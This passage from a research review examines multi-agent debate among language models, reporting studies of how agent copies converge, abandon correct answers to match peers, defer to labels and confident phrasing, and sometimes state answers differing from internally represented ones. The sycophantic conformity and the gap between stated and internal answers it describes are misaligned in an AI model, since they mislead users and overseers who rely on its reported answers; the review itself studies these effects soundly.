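| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 83.5 | 81.2 | 84.1 | 62.0 | 65.3 | 65.3 |

For Qwen and Llama, debate produced 8 to 21 points more agreement than revising alone. Unrelated text never produced more agreement than revising alone, so the extra agreement came from reading about the question. The extra agreement didn't make the vote more accurate. Debate scored below the no-peer control in all six rows, although the gaps for Llama are small enough that they could be due to chance. Qwen's 6-point deficit on MMLU-Hard also didn't hold at a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.4, where debate scored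 61.7 per cent and the control 60.0.

On GSM-Hard, the Qwen copies began with 58.4 per cent agreement. Debate raised it by 25 points and revising alone raised it by nearly 15, so more than half of the rise did not require peers. On MMLU-Hard, where the copies began at 87.2 per cent, debate raised agreement by only 3 points. Copies that revised alone agreed less than they had at the start, so the main effect of peers there was to keep copies that already agreed from diverging.

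Lower initial agreement made little difference to agreement after debate. At the higher temperature, Qwen's initial agreement on GSM-Hard was 49.5 per cent, but debate raised it to 82.5 per cent.

### Three measures of harm

The best-known figure from this study is a "modal sycophancy" rate of up to 85.5 per cent. Bertalanič and Fortuna describe this as the chance that an agent abandons its own reasoning to adopt the most common peer answer, but the rate seems to include agents that held the majority answer all along. They say that it does include such agents in an additional test with copies of Qwen3-8B, a model that reasons at length before answering. In that test, 97.4 per cent of the agents matched the majority on MMLU-Hard in the last round, but only 2.2 per cent had just changed their answer.

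The 85.5 per cent rate comes from Qwen2.5-7B on MMLU-Hard, where the copies' agreement was already 87.2 per cent before they read anything. It therefore mostly reflects that earlier agreement and cannot show how many agents changed their answers to match their peers. The unrelated-text control is not a useful baseline, because it compares an agent's answer letter with the letters that peers chose for other questions. Its rate of 25.4 per cent is about what chance would give.

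The second measure is the share of correct answers that agents abandoned from one round to the next. In the last round of debate, it was between 6.9 and 21.4 per cent in five of the six combinations of model and test set. Qwen copies abandoned 6.9 per cent of their correct answers on GSM-Hard under debate and 6.2 per cent in the control, where they revised alone, so peers can explain little of that loss.

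Ministral is the exception. On GSM-Hard, its copies abandoned 70 per cent of their correct answers under debate. They also ended up agreeing less than they did without peers, so this was not ordinary conformity. Unrelated text alone cut the accuracy of the vote from 48.3 to 31.3 per cent, more than half of the total loss. Ministral seems to do badly with long prompts full of other solutions, whatever those solutions are about. The panel still lost correct answers because of debate. In 100 cases, the vote was right after solitary revision and wrong after debate, and in 56 of these, most of the ten copies had been right at round 0.

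The third measure counts questions where at least one copy has the right answer at the end but the vote is wrong. Under debate, this happened on 5.7 to 32.3 per cent of questions. Bertalanič and Fortuna treat these as correct answers that the panel discarded because of sycophancy. However, on MMLU-Hard such questions were more common without peers for every model (for Llama, 41.7 per cent without peers and 24.3 per cent with them). Copies that revise alone keep a wider range of answers, so at least one of them is more likely to be right. With four options, even ten random guesses would include the right answer 94 per cent of the time.

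### Two, four or nine peers

Bertalanič and Fortuna showed each Qwen copy two or four of its nine peers, chosen at random, to see how much exposure is needed to produce agreement. The first row below is the no-peer control. Agreement and accuracy are percentages, and tokens are the panel's total per question.

| Peers shown | GSM-Hard: agreement | GSM-Hard: accuracy | GSM-Hard: tokens | MMLU-Hard: agreement | MMLU-Hard: accuracy | MMLU-Hard: tokens |
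|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73.0 | 61.0 | 5,396 | 81.7 | 66.7 | 6,170 |
| 2 | 78.4 | 59.7 | 8,251 | 81.6 | 60.7 | 7,854 |
| 4 | 82.1 | 56.7 | 11,134 | 85.4 | 59.7 | 10,316 |
| 9 | 83.5 | 58.8 | 18,240 | 90.1 | 60.7 | 17,401 |

They conclude that conformity begins with as few as two peers, because 69 to 77 per cent of agents with two peers matched the majority. That rate includes agents that never changed their answers, so the agreement columns are a better guide, and they rise more gradually. On MMLU-Hard, copies that saw two peers agreed no more than copies that saw none. The gradual rise fits Okawa's formula, in which the pull on a copy grows with the number of peers it reads. Accuracy was lower with two peers than with none, but adding more peers did not change it consistently.

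Nearly all of the extra tokens in debate are read rather than written. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen panel read 3,060 tokens per question without peers and 15,812 in debate, while the tokens it wrote rose only from 2,336 to 2,428. A single Qwen copy told to work carefully and check its answer did better than debate on MMLU-Hard, scoring 66.7 per cent with only 619 tokens. On GSM-Hard, the same instruction fell well short of debate, with 43.5 per cent against 58.8.

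All three main models are small and predate the current generation. In a preliminary test of the larger Qwen2.5-32B on 100 GSM-Hard problems, agreement reached 96.5 per cent with debate and 79.3 per cent without peers. No panel changed its answer in the last round of debate. The vote was right 58.6 per cent of the time after debate and 63.0 per cent without peers.

### Answers that change without any peer

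Hao and colleagues measured the effect of peers on each copy separately. They used the 1,040 MMLU-Pro questions on which five copies of GPT-4o had disagreed at round 0 and for which they had complete records. Each copy answered every question again once with nothing from its peers, once with their answers, and once with their answers and reasoning, starting from its own round 0 answer each time. This gave 5,200 cases, one for each copy on each question.

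The copies changed 37.0 per cent of their answers with no peer information, 46.8 per cent after seeing the peers' answers and 50.6 per cent after also reading the reasoning.

The strict-conformity rate covers only the 3,277 cases in which a copy kept its answer in the no-peer control. In 960 of them, the copy switched to a peer's answer when it saw the peers' answers without their reasoning, so the rate is 29.3 per cent. The table covers all the cases and places each in the first row that fits.

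| What the copy did | Cases | Share of all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its answer with no peer information | 1,923 | 37.0% |
| Kept it alone, but took a peer's answer after seeing the answers | 960 | 18.5% |
| Kept it in both conditions, but took a peer's answer after reading the reasoning | 487 | 9.4% |
| Changed in some other way | 143 | 2.8% |
| Never changed | 1,687 | 32.4% |

Even the strict rate probably overstates the effect of peers, because GPT-4o's answers vary between runs. On GPQA-Diamond, two replies to the same round 0 prompt disagreed 22.4 per cent of the time.

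In the published counts, 1,094 copies changed their answer only after seeing their peers' answers, and 581 changed only in the control. These counts would be about equal if only chance separated the two conditions, so subtracting the second from the first roughly corrects for chance. The difference of 513 cases, about 10 per cent of the total, is the net number of changes that the peers' answers added. It leaves out cases where a copy would have changed anyway but its peers affected which answer it chose.

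The rates also depend heavily on the model. On MMLU-Pro, copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9 per cent of their answers without peers, and copies of Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1 per cent. Seeing peers' answers lowered the Qwen3-Plus rate to 47.8 per cent. The strict-conformity rates were about 22 per cent for DeepSeek and 39 per cent for Qwen3-Plus.

### How many peers have to be right

In the 960 GPT-4o cases of strict conformity, the copy corrected a wrong answer 349 times, replaced a right answer with a wrong one 295 times, and replaced one wrong answer with another 316 times. A copy can adopt the right answer from a peer only if a peer has it. Where a copy was wrong and did not change its answer when it reconsidered alone, no peer was correct in 49 per cent of cases, and a majority of peers were correct in only 11 per cent.

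Hao and colleagues tested how much this matters by constructing the peers' answers from the answer key. They chose 250 questions that a copy had answered incorrectly at round 0 and on which it had kept its answer in the control. They then showed the copy four peer answers, without reasoning, of which none, one, two or three were correct.

| Correct peers out of four | Copies that then answered correctly |
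|---|---|
| 0 | 5.6% |
| 1 | 14.0% |
| 2 | 61.2% |
| 3 | 89.2% |

With one correct peer, the other three still gave the same wrong answer, and few copies sided with the minority. Adding a second correct peer broke up that majority and brought by far the largest gain. The copies mostly went by how many peers gave each answer, but they had little else to go on, since no peer offered an argument. Every copy also began with a wrong answer, so the test doesn't show how well copies with a correct answer resist a wrong majority.

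When copies in the real panels changed their answers, they somewhat favoured the correct one. Hao and colleagues compared stable copies whose initial answers had equal support from peers. Those that were wrong and had a correct peer switched to the right answer 33 per cent of the time, while those that were right switched to a wrong answer 24 per cent of the time. Copies that only counted answers, as in the neutral model of Choi and colleagues, would not favour the correct answer.

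This preference made individual copies more accurate, but not the vote. On the disputed questions, the average copy was right 42.2 per cent of the time after reconsidering alone and 45.9 per cent after reading its peers' reasoning. The vote was right 77.35 per cent of the time with or without peers, because reading the reasoning corrected it on 107 questions and made it wrong on 107 others, compared with the no-peer control. Many individual corrections could not change the vote because the panel already had a correct majority.

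### A mixed panel and a ladder of controls

Shu asked seven models from seven companies to judge whether computer programs were correct, and checked their verdicts by running the programs. The study is useful here because it breaks down the second round in more detail than either study of copies does, but its figures don't measure how copies behave.

The judges first gave verdicts on 600 programs without seeing one another's. In each of three later rounds, every judge read the other six judges' verdicts and short extracts of their reasoning. The table shows percentages for the 291 programs on which every judge gave a readable verdict in every round.

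| Round | Unanimous verdicts | Judges' verdicts that changed | Accuracy of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39.5 | – | 91.8 |
| 1 | 95.2 | 11.8 | 92.4 |
| 2 | 98.6 | 0.7 | 92.4 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 0.1 | 92.4 |

About 93 per cent of the rise in unanimity came in the first round of exchange. Accuracy rose by two programs. In a slightly larger sample, 96.3 per cent of the verdicts that changed in the first round moved towards the majority the judge had seen.

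To test whether the judges followed the majority because they saw it, Shu reran the first exchange with parts of it removed. In one version, the judges saw no peers and were asked to look carefully again. In another, they saw invented verdicts with stock justifications. Each invented verdict had an 82 per cent chance of being "correct", regardless of the program, which matched the overall rate of "correct" verdicts at round 0. In a third version, they saw their peers' real verdicts without reasons. The next table gives the results for the 280 programs with readable verdicts in every version.

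| What the judges saw | Unanimous verdicts | Share of the rise under full debate |
|---|---|---|
| Round 0, no exchange | 43.2% | – |
| No peers, second look | 83.6% | 79.6% |
| Random verdicts | 78.2% | 69.0% |
| Peers' real verdicts | 89.6% | 91.5% |
| Real verdicts and reasons | 93.9% | 100% |

A second look alone produced four fifths of the rise in unanimity. Showing real verdicts added 6 points, and including the reasons added another 4.3 (margin of error 0.7 to 8.1). Even that last gain may not come from persuasion, because adding the reasons also makes the prompt longer and changes its layout.

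The judges changed between 10 and 12 per cent of their verdicts in every version. Peers mainly affected the direction of the changes. When the peer verdicts were random, and so carried no information about the program, 89.5 per cent of the changes still went towards the majority shown.

The share of convergence that occurs without peers varies across studies. It was about 80 per cent for Shu's judges, 58 per cent for the Qwen copies on GSM-Hard and just over a third for the panels that Batra and colleagues followed for twelve rounds. The three studies measure agreement differently, and Shu's judges had only two verdicts to choose from, which makes unanimity easier to reach.

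### How unreadable replies distort the count

Before the exchange, 25 per cent of all 600 programs had a unanimous verdict. After one round, 93.8 per cent of the programs still in the study did. Comparing these figures overstates the rise by about 13 points, because the programs that dropped out were the contested ones.

Shu removed a program as soon as any judge's reply contained no readable verdict, which left 323 programs after one round and 291 after three. Of the programs removed in the first exchange, 31.1 per cent had split the judges four to three at round 0, compared with 3.7 per cent of those that remained. Shu therefore compares rounds only on programs that remained through all of them, which makes the comparison fair but restricts it to easier cases.

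One judge, Doubao-Seed-1.6, was involved in 256 of the 277 losses in the first exchange. The pattern does not depend on that judge, because unanimity among the other six still rose from 55.4 to 95.3 per cent in one round. Panels of copies can have the same problem. Bertalanič and Fortuna first limited replies on MMLU-Hard to 350 tokens, and 82 per cent of Ministral's final debate replies ended before the answer. The results above use a limit of 1,024 tokens, which removed the problem for Ministral.

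### Agreeing for different reasons, or agreeing less

Agents that give the same answer may still disagree about why it is right. Wang and Yang (2026), in *The Consistency Illusion*, illustrate this with three agents that recommend the drug atropine for a dangerously slow heartbeat but give three incompatible explanations of how it works.

To measure such differences, they ran three copies of Qwen 2.5 72B on about 500 questions each from MedQA and MedThink-Bench, two sets of medical questions. They split each solution into steps and matched every step with the most similar step from another copy that chose the same answer. They then calculated the average similarity in meaning and used a separate model to flag contradictions.

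After one round of debate, the share of matched steps that contradicted each other fell from 10.4 to 3.5 per cent on MedQA and from 14.4 to 5.4 per cent on MedThink-Bench. Similarity also fell, from 0.801 to 0.787 on MedQA and from 0.801 to 0.769 on MedThink-Bench. The copies contradicted one another less, but their reasoning also had less in common, which Wang and Yang call the consistency illusion.

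The drop in similarity is small, and the debate may not have caused it. The first prompt told the copies to think step by step, while the debate prompt asked only for an answer in light of the other solutions. Shorter or vaguer explanations could lower the score even if the copies had read nothing from their peers. A control that used the second prompt without peer answers would settle this, but the study compares debate only with first answers. The combined score for similarity and contradictions also correlates only loosely (0.26) with the ratings of three medically trained readers.

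The same debate reduced agreement on the answers themselves. The share of questions on which the three copies reached no majority rose from 0.4 to 15.2 per cent on MedQA and from 5.6 to 14.2 per cent on MedThink-Bench. With three copies, no majority should mean three different answers. But the reported accuracy on MedQA stayed at about 84 per cent, which would be hard to achieve if the copies were split three ways on 15 per cent of the questions. Some of these cases may be replies that the scoring program could not use. The effect also depends on the model, since with Llama 3.3 70B only 2 per cent of MedThink-Bench questions lacked a majority after debate.

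A stricter format removed most of the disagreement. Wang and Yang told the copies to support each claim with a named medical fact and to say whether they agreed with their peers' claims. After debate in this format, only 0.4 per cent of questions on either set lacked a majority, and similarity rose to about 0.91. On both sets, the vote's accuracy was 2.4 points lower than that of a vote without debate, a difference that could be chance.

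Researchers can also look for disagreement inside the model. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses two-step questions, such as finding a book's author and then the author's birthplace. It searches for the intermediate fact, here the author, in agents that had given in to their peers, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into words. Among 49 agents that gave in at every round, the original fact still appeared in 86 per cent of cases in round 1 and 54 per cent in round 3.

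An agent's internal answer is not necessarily more accurate than its stated one. *Silent Dissent* let three copies debate freely and compared a vote on their stated answers with a vote on the internal answers that the tool read. In round 1, the stated vote was at least as accurate for every model tested. For Qwen3.6-27B, the stated vote's accuracy then fell to 30 per cent in round 2 and was 44 per cent in round 3, while the internal vote's accuracy stayed between 66 and 69 per cent.

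### What agreement after a debate is worth

Batra and colleagues estimate how many independent voters an agreeing panel is worth. For three copies whose results have correlation γ, the number is 3/(1 + 2γ), which falls from 3 to 1 as γ rises from 0 to 1. On questions that divided the copies at round 0, panels were worth 1.02 to 1.07 voters after twelve rounds of debate and 1.70 to 2.10 after twelve solitary revisions.

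Copies often end up agreeing on the answer most of them gave at the start. In Batra and colleagues' debates, when three copies started with a two-to-one split and were unanimous after three rounds, they settled on the original majority's answer in 73 to 83 per cent of cases. Unanimous wrong answers were also 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more common than in the no-peer control. The third copy's switch adds little evidence for the answer if that copy would have joined whichever side had two members.

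Debate can also remove dissent, which is a useful warning that a panel may be wrong. At round 0, Shu's panel was wrong on 24 of the 291 programs, and at least one judge dissented on 16 of those. By round 3, it was wrong on 22, all unanimously, and replacing one judge's vote with a test result no longer changed any decision.

Losing dissent matters more when the vote is close, because the majority is then more likely to be wrong. The judges had split on 176 of those 291 programs, and the majority was wrong on 9 per cent of these, compared with 7 per cent of the unanimous ones, so a lone dissenter was a weak sign that the majority was wrong. Among all 600 programs at round 0, the majority was wrong on 35 per cent of the four-to-three splits and 14 per cent of the rest.

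A developer can use rising agreement to tell when further rounds have stopped changing anything, but not to tell whether peers caused the change, whether any agent found an argument convincing, or whether the answer is right. A developer who wants to use agreement as a sign of reliability should record it at round 0, before the agents have read one another's answers. Even then it can mislead, since Shu's seven judges, all different models, were unanimously wrong on eight programs before any exchange, and copies of one model share more of their training than those judges did.

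## What makes an agent give up its answer

In 1951 the psychologist Solomon Asch reported an experiment in which a volunteer and seven to nine other people said aloud which of three lines matched a target line. The right answer was obvious, but the others were actors who answered first, and on certain trials they all named the same wrong line. Volunteers gave that wrong answer on about 32 per cent of those trials. The rate fell to about 5.5 per cent when one actor gave the right answer. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani, 2026) recounts these results and adapts the experiment for language models.

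In 1955 Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard distinguished two reasons for going along with a group. Under informational influence, people treat the others' answers as evidence, which can be reasonable. Under normative influence, they want the group's approval.

Suppose a question has two possible answers and an agent is 60 per cent sure of its own, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Three peers give the other answer, and each peer is right 60 per cent of the time. If all the errors are independent, each peer multiplies the odds of the other answer by 1.5. That answer is then 69 per cent likely to be right, and the agent should switch. An agent that started out 90 per cent sure should keep its own answer. But if the three peers always make the same mistakes, they count as one peer, and the agent that was 60 per cent sure has no reason to prefer either answer.

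Copies of one model fall somewhere between these extremes. A confident tone or a label is evidence only if it tends to accompany correct answers. An agent that responds to it when it doesn't is deferring to how an answer is presented.

### Asch's experiment with scripted peers

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Conformity in Large Language Models*, adapted the experiment to four small open models of that year: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B v0.3, Qwen2-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each model read a question and a transcript of answers from one to nine participants, all written by the researchers, then gave its own answer. In their example, a model correctly names Peterhouse as the oldest college in Cambridge when it answers alone, but switches to King's College after all the other participants give that answer.

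The conformity rate is the share of questions on which the model gives the participants' answer, and the resistance rate is the share on which it repeats its own. The two rates need not add up to 100 per cent, because the model sometimes gives a third answer. The program always chose the most likely token, so few of the changes of answer can be due to sampling.

Of the factual questions, the researchers kept only those the model had answered correctly alone, and the peers' scripted answers were all wrong, so any change was a mistake. The test measures how often a model gives up a right answer, but not whether it would follow peers who were right.

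The chat version of Llama-3-8B conformed more and resisted less as participants were added, on four sets of factual questions and two sets of opinion questions. In a control on MMLU, the participants gave randomly chosen wrong answers, and adding more of them barely affected accuracy. The loss of accuracy therefore came from participants repeating the same answer rather than from the group conversation itself.

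### How many peers, and whether they all agree

Part of a majority's effect comes from repeating the same answer in the prompt. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the list of identical answers with one line saying that all earlier participants had chosen B, conformity fell substantially. The line gave the model the same information, so much of the original effect came from how the answers were presented.

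Current models conform too. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou (2026), in *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models*, tested two models each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, including GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The test used ten sentences with a blank, such as one about the "____ destruction of the rainforest". Each model first filled each blank 100 times, which showed the words it preferred. It then chose between options 100 times alone and 100 times after reading that one, two, five or ten other participants had all picked the word it chose less often.

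The table shows how much more often the models chose the participants' word when there were ten participants. In each case, the alternative was the word the model wrote most often.

| Word the participants chose | Average rise, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Another word the model often wrote itself | 49 |
| A word it never wrote, with nearly the same meaning | 30 |
| A word it never wrote, with partly the same meaning | 24 |
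| A word it never wrote, with a different meaning | 0 |

A single participant produced a 22-point rise for words the model often wrote itself. The effect grew as the number of participants increased to five, then changed by less than 3 points between five and ten. With ten participants, the effect ranged from 33 points for Claude Opus 5.5 to 73 for Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Rajasekaran and Vasileiou describe the first row as informational influence and the others as closer to normative influence, though they do not claim that models feel social pressure. A general urge to fit in should pull a model towards whatever the group says, so it is hard to explain the zero in the last row that way. The models seem to have used the participants' choices as a hint when choosing between words they already found acceptable. Since several words can fit such a blank, following the hint was rarely a mistake.

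Unanimity had a large effect on Asch's volunteers, but the evidence for models is mixed. Soffer and colleagues tested twelve open models on nine tasks, including a text version of the line test, exam questions and logic problems. When seven peers gave the same wrong answer, the models switched to it in 13.3 per cent of trials. When the peers belonged to the model's own group, the rate was 16.7 per cent when no peer gave the right answer and 16.4 per cent when one peer from that group did. They describe conflicting results from earlier studies, in which a few correct peers reduced conformity on visual tasks but a single correct ally increased it in most models on multiple-choice questions. Zhu and colleagues found that even an extra peer with a different wrong answer reduced conformity.

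In a live debate, agents can face majority pressure that no one has scripted. In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), panels of three agents, most of them combining different models, solved puzzles about knights who tell the truth, knaves who lie and spies who may do either. The agents discussed one character at a time, then decided whether to revise their view of that character. Agents that began in a correct majority finished with the right answer more than 97 per cent of the time. After beginning in a wrong majority, Gemini 2.5 Flash reached the right answer in 34.4 per cent of cases, GPT-5 mini in 30.0 per cent and the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, in one of the panels, in 3.6 per cent.

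Wu and colleagues conclude that majority pressure suppresses correction, especially in weaker models. But a weak model may stay wrong because it cannot solve the puzzle, and the study did not test how often it would correct its answer without peers.

Another model, DeepSeek-R1, rated the soundness of each argument. Agents that followed highly rated arguments were right more than 90 per cent of the time, while those that did not were usually right less than 55 per cent of the time. This looks like reasonable deference, but a capable rater probably gives higher marks to arguments that reach the right conclusion, which would produce some of the gap by itself.

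### The agent's own uncertainty

An agent that is less sure of its answer has more reason to defer, and models are more likely to do so. Zhu and colleagues measured how much probability each model gave its chosen option on MMLU before it saw any participants' answers. This probability was higher on questions where the model never gave in than on those where it gave in at least once. They found the same pattern on open-ended questions, where they estimated confidence from how consistent a model's repeated answers were.

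Agents also conformed more in harder subjects. Across the 57 subjects in MMLU, the correlation between the accuracy of Llama-3-8B's chat version and its conformity rate was −0.78. The test includes only questions the model answered correctly on its own. In a hard subject, a larger share of those correct answers are lucky guesses, which an agent has little basis for keeping.

The direction of this effect is reasonable, but its size may not be. Judging the size requires knowing how often the peers are right, and in the 2024 tests they never were. A model that gave in on half of its uncertain answers might defer too much in those tests but about the right amount in a panel whose other members are usually correct.

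Models conform less when they reason step by step before answering. The 13.3 per cent rate that Soffer and colleagues measured came from models that answered immediately, and it fell to 6.7 per cent when the same models reasoned first. The reasoning made the tasks easier, so the models had less need of others' answers. But it may also make agents less likely to change their answers in general. Soffer and colleagues cite work by Qu and colleagues (2026) in which step-by-step reasoning also made models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

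### The peer's stated confidence

Zhu and colleagues varied how the scripted participants phrased their answers. A plain participant gave only the answer, such as "Kings", while a neutral one said "I think it is Kings". A confident participant said it was sure, and an uncertain one said it was guessing. On MMLU, neutral phrasing raised conformity above the plain version in all four models, and confident phrasing raised it further. Compared with neutral phrasing, uncertain phrasing lowered conformity in Llama-3 and Gemma-2 but raised it in Mistral and Qwen2.

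Following confident peers makes sense only if they are right more often. Two recent studies suggest that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether it is right. In one of them, *More Debate, Same Evidence* (Ji, 2026), three copies of GPT-5.5 Chat acted as a sceptic, an advocate and a subject expert, and judged whether a piece of evidence supported a claim. After they had read one another's arguments, their confidence correlated only weakly with correctness (0.10) and much more strongly with the confidence they had stated before the exchange (0.69). Verdicts with confidence between 0.6 and 0.7 were right 62.9 per cent of the time, compared with about 58 per cent for those with confidence of 0.9 or more.

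In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) studied models' confidence in winning rather than in being correct. Ten models from 2024 and 2025 argued assigned sides in policy debates. After each of three speeches, each model privately bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning.

| Opponent | Average bet after first speech | Average bet after last speech |
|---|---|---|
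| A different model | 72.9 | 83.3 |
| A copy of itself, described as equally capable | 64.1 | 75.2 |
| A copy of itself, with the odds stated as exactly 50% | 50.0 | 57.1 |

Bets by two copies should add up to about 100, but the closing bets in the second row add up to about 150. Each model bet before reading its opponent's latest speech, so it had new arguments for only one side. That may explain some of the rise, although a well-calibrated debater would account for the speech it had not yet read.

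These debaters became more confident when opposed, while the agents of Du and colleagues gave up their answers easily. The difference probably comes from the task, since a debater with an assigned side cannot switch. Still, if agents in a panel became more confident merely by arguing, their peers would be wrong to treat that confidence as new evidence.

The probabilities that a model gives its own tokens offer another measure of confidence. In *The Confident Liar* (Keramati, Cheok and colleagues, 2026), one copy of GPT-4o-mini argued for an essay's score and another criticised the argument. GPT-5-mini then graded the reasoning of both. Across the grading criteria, the average correlation between token probabilities and grades was 0.34 for the first copy and 0.18 for the critic. Both figures are inflated, because Keramati and colleagues tried many ways of summarising the probabilities and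 reported the strongest correlation for each criterion. They also compare confidence with judged quality, not with whether the final score was right. If this pattern holds more widely, token probabilities would be less useful for the critic, whose job is to find mistakes, than for the first copy.

### Training agents to report how sure they are

Zhu and colleagues proved in 2026 that confidence could break the martingale if it did track correctness. The three agents in the counting model each start out 2/3 likely to be right. If right answers get a weight of 1.5 and wrong ones 0.5, one exchange raises the expected belief in the right answer from 0.67 to 0.76. If the weights are swapped, it falls to 0.57.

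The same researchers trained two small models so that their confidence would track correctness. Each copy gave its answer with a confidence from 0 to 10, which the researchers converted to a probability w. The training reward included a term proportional to log w when the answer was right and log(1 − w) when it was wrong. This favours accurate confidence, since a copy that is right 70 per cent of the time averages −0.61 if it reports 0.7 and −0.76 if it reports 0.9. A second term rewarded correct answers given after reading the peers' answers and confidence, to teach the copies to use what they read.

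They combined this with more varied first answers by drawing ten and keeping a set of five with as many different answers as possible. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of questions with at least one right answer among the five rose from 79 to 91 per cent. The next table gives average accuracy, in per cent, over six test sets covering mathematics, science, common sense and general knowledge.

| Condition | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
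|---|---|---|
| Vote without debate | 74.3 | 68.5 |
| Ordinary debate | 70.3 | 66.7 |
| Debate from varied first answers | 74.9 | 69.5 |
| Debate with trained confidence | 75.5 | 70.9 |
| Both changes | 76.0 | 70.8 |
| Varied answers, training without the confidence reward | 74.0 | 70.0 |

With both changes, debate beat the vote by 1.7 points for Qwen and 2.4 for Llama. The vote is an imperfect baseline because it appears to come from untrained copies, and training on four of the six test sets may have made the models better at answering those questions. The last row compares the confidence reward more fairly, against similar training without it. The reward added 2.0 points for Qwen and 0.9 for Llama.

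Varied first answers alone did not always help. On the full MMLU set, debates that started from them scored about 2 points below the vote for both models, though they beat ordinary debate. The variety may have removed the right answer's lead in the vote.

Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, warn that filtering replies by confidence can make blind conformity worse. Models often give wrong reasoning high confidence, even after calibration, so a rule that passes on only confident replies can spread errors. They make the same objection to perplexity, a measure of how predictable a text is to the model, because fluent text can be wrong. They base the warning on earlier research, not their own test, but Ji's figures show how a filter could have this effect. Verdicts with confidence of at least 0.9 were right less often than those between 0.6 and 0.7, so a filter with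 a 0.9 cutoff would have kept the less accurate of the two groups.

Simply showing agents one another's confidence scores may do very little. In the logic puzzles of Wu, Li and Li, sharing self-reported scores had no significant effect on accuracy or agreement. The agents had not been trained to report confidence or to use it.

### Labels that say who is speaking

In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) extended their counting model to measure how much an agent's answer depends on the prompt labelling each reply as its own or a peer's. Suppose an agent disagrees with one peer, and its belief gives its own answer a count of 2 and the peer's a count of 1. If it adds 1 for each reply, it next gives its own answer with probability 3/5. If it adds 3 for the peer's reply and 1 for its own, it gives the peer's answer with probability 4/7, so it will probably switch to the answer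 it believed less.

In general, the probability of taking the peer's answer minus the probability of repeating one's own is

(belief in peer's answer − belief in own answer + weight of peer − weight of self) / total,

where the total is the sum of all the agent's counts after the update. Between identical copies the difference in belief averages out to zero, because each copy is as likely as the other to have given either answer. Any consistent lean must then come from the weights. Removing the labels should remove it, since the agent can no longer tell whose reply is whose.

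Choi and colleagues ran this test with five copies of a model, each reading one peer's answer. With labels, copies of Qwen2.5-32B that disagreed with their peer on professional medicine questions took its answer 80.0 per cent of the time and kept their own 19.2 per cent of the time. Without labels, the figures were 51.2 and 48.8 per cent. Across five models and four test sets, labels made copies defer more to their peer in 18 of 20 cases. Both exceptions involved Mistral-7B, which favoured its own answers on school mathematics.

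The peer label does not indicate whether a reply is right, so the extra switching was a response to the label itself. This switching also did more harm than good. Removing the labels from the Qwen2.5-32B debates on medicine made copies with a right answer and a wrong peer 64 per cent less likely to switch to a wrong answer, but made copies with a wrong answer and a right peer only 15 per cent less likely to correct it. Even without labels, copies of Llama-3.1-8B repeated their own answers more often than they took the peer's on the same questions (55 against 39 per cent), perhaps because of the order or wording of the replies.

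These changes in individual answers do not necessarily affect the panel's accuracy. When Ji varied anonymity among the three GPT-5.5 copies, accuracy changed by at most one or two points on the three test sets.

Soffer and colleagues used labels to divide the agents into groups. An AI agent faced seven peers that gave a wrong answer. The prompt described these peers as AI assistants or humans, as members of the agent's own model family or of the GPT family, or as members of "Group Blue" or "Group Green". The table shows the percentage of cases in which the agents adopted the wrong answer. Without labels, the rate was 13.3 per cent.

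| Type of label | Peers in the agent's group | Peers in the other group |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
| Model family | 16.4 | 6.9 |

The meaningless colours had the largest effect of the three, mainly by making agents reject the other group. The effect is stronger in people. In a 1990 experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, conformity rose from 32 to 58 per cent when the wrong answer came from a person's own group and fell to 8 per cent when it came from another group.

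A single correct peer from outside the agent's group could even increase conformity, which rose to 21.4 per cent when the wrong majority belonged to the agent's group. Most of these group effects disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. Models that answered at once were also influenced by a credential that has little bearing on whether a peer can solve a science problem. They followed a wrong majority in 19.6 per cent of answers when it was described as "safety-aligned" and in 6.2 per cent when it was described as not safety-aligned.

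The row for model family covers the condition closest to telling an agent that its peers are copies of itself. The rise from 13.3 to 16.4 per cent was not statistically significant. It became significant when the researchers left out Llama-3.2-3B, which was unusually conformist without labels and less so with any label. A result that depends on dropping one of twelve models is weak evidence. Prasad and Nguyen pitted models against identical copies, but they measured the debaters' bets rather than their willingness to switch answers. Neither study shows how learning that a peer is an exact copy affects an agent's willingness to defer. The earlier calculation implies that the agent should defer less, because the copy is likely to share its mistakes.

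### Training that rewards agreement

Du and colleagues, like Bertalanič and Fortuna, say that agents agree readily because they were trained on human approval. Zhu and colleagues report results that complicate this explanation. They compared the chat version of each model with its base version, which has learned only to continue text. Instruction tuning, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced conformity in all four families. The reduction was large for Llama-3 and Gemma-2 and small for Mistral and Qwen2, which conformed little to begin with.

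The same held for sycophancy towards a user. On trivia questions where the user suggested a wrong answer, the base version of Llama-3-8B accepted it 63 per cent of the time and the chat version 25 per cent.

Base models may conform for a simpler reason that doesn't involve a wish for approval. After a transcript in which five participants in a row choose B, the most natural continuation is a sixth who chooses B. Conformity dropped when one summary line replaced the repeated answers, which fits this explanation.

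Training on human preferences could still make agents more deferential. Instruction tuning often combines it with practice on example answers, which might reduce copying by more than preference training increases deference. Comparing one model just before and just after the preference stage, with the same scripted peers, would isolate the effect of preference training.

Soffer and colleagues found that a wrong AI majority swayed models more often (17.4 per cent) than a wrong human majority did (11.8 per cent), the reverse of what we would expect if models had learned mainly to please people. However, humans were the only outside group whose label did not significantly reduce conformity. They suggest that training to defer to people may have kept models from discounting human answers as they do those of other outsiders, or that models already assume unlabelled participants are human.

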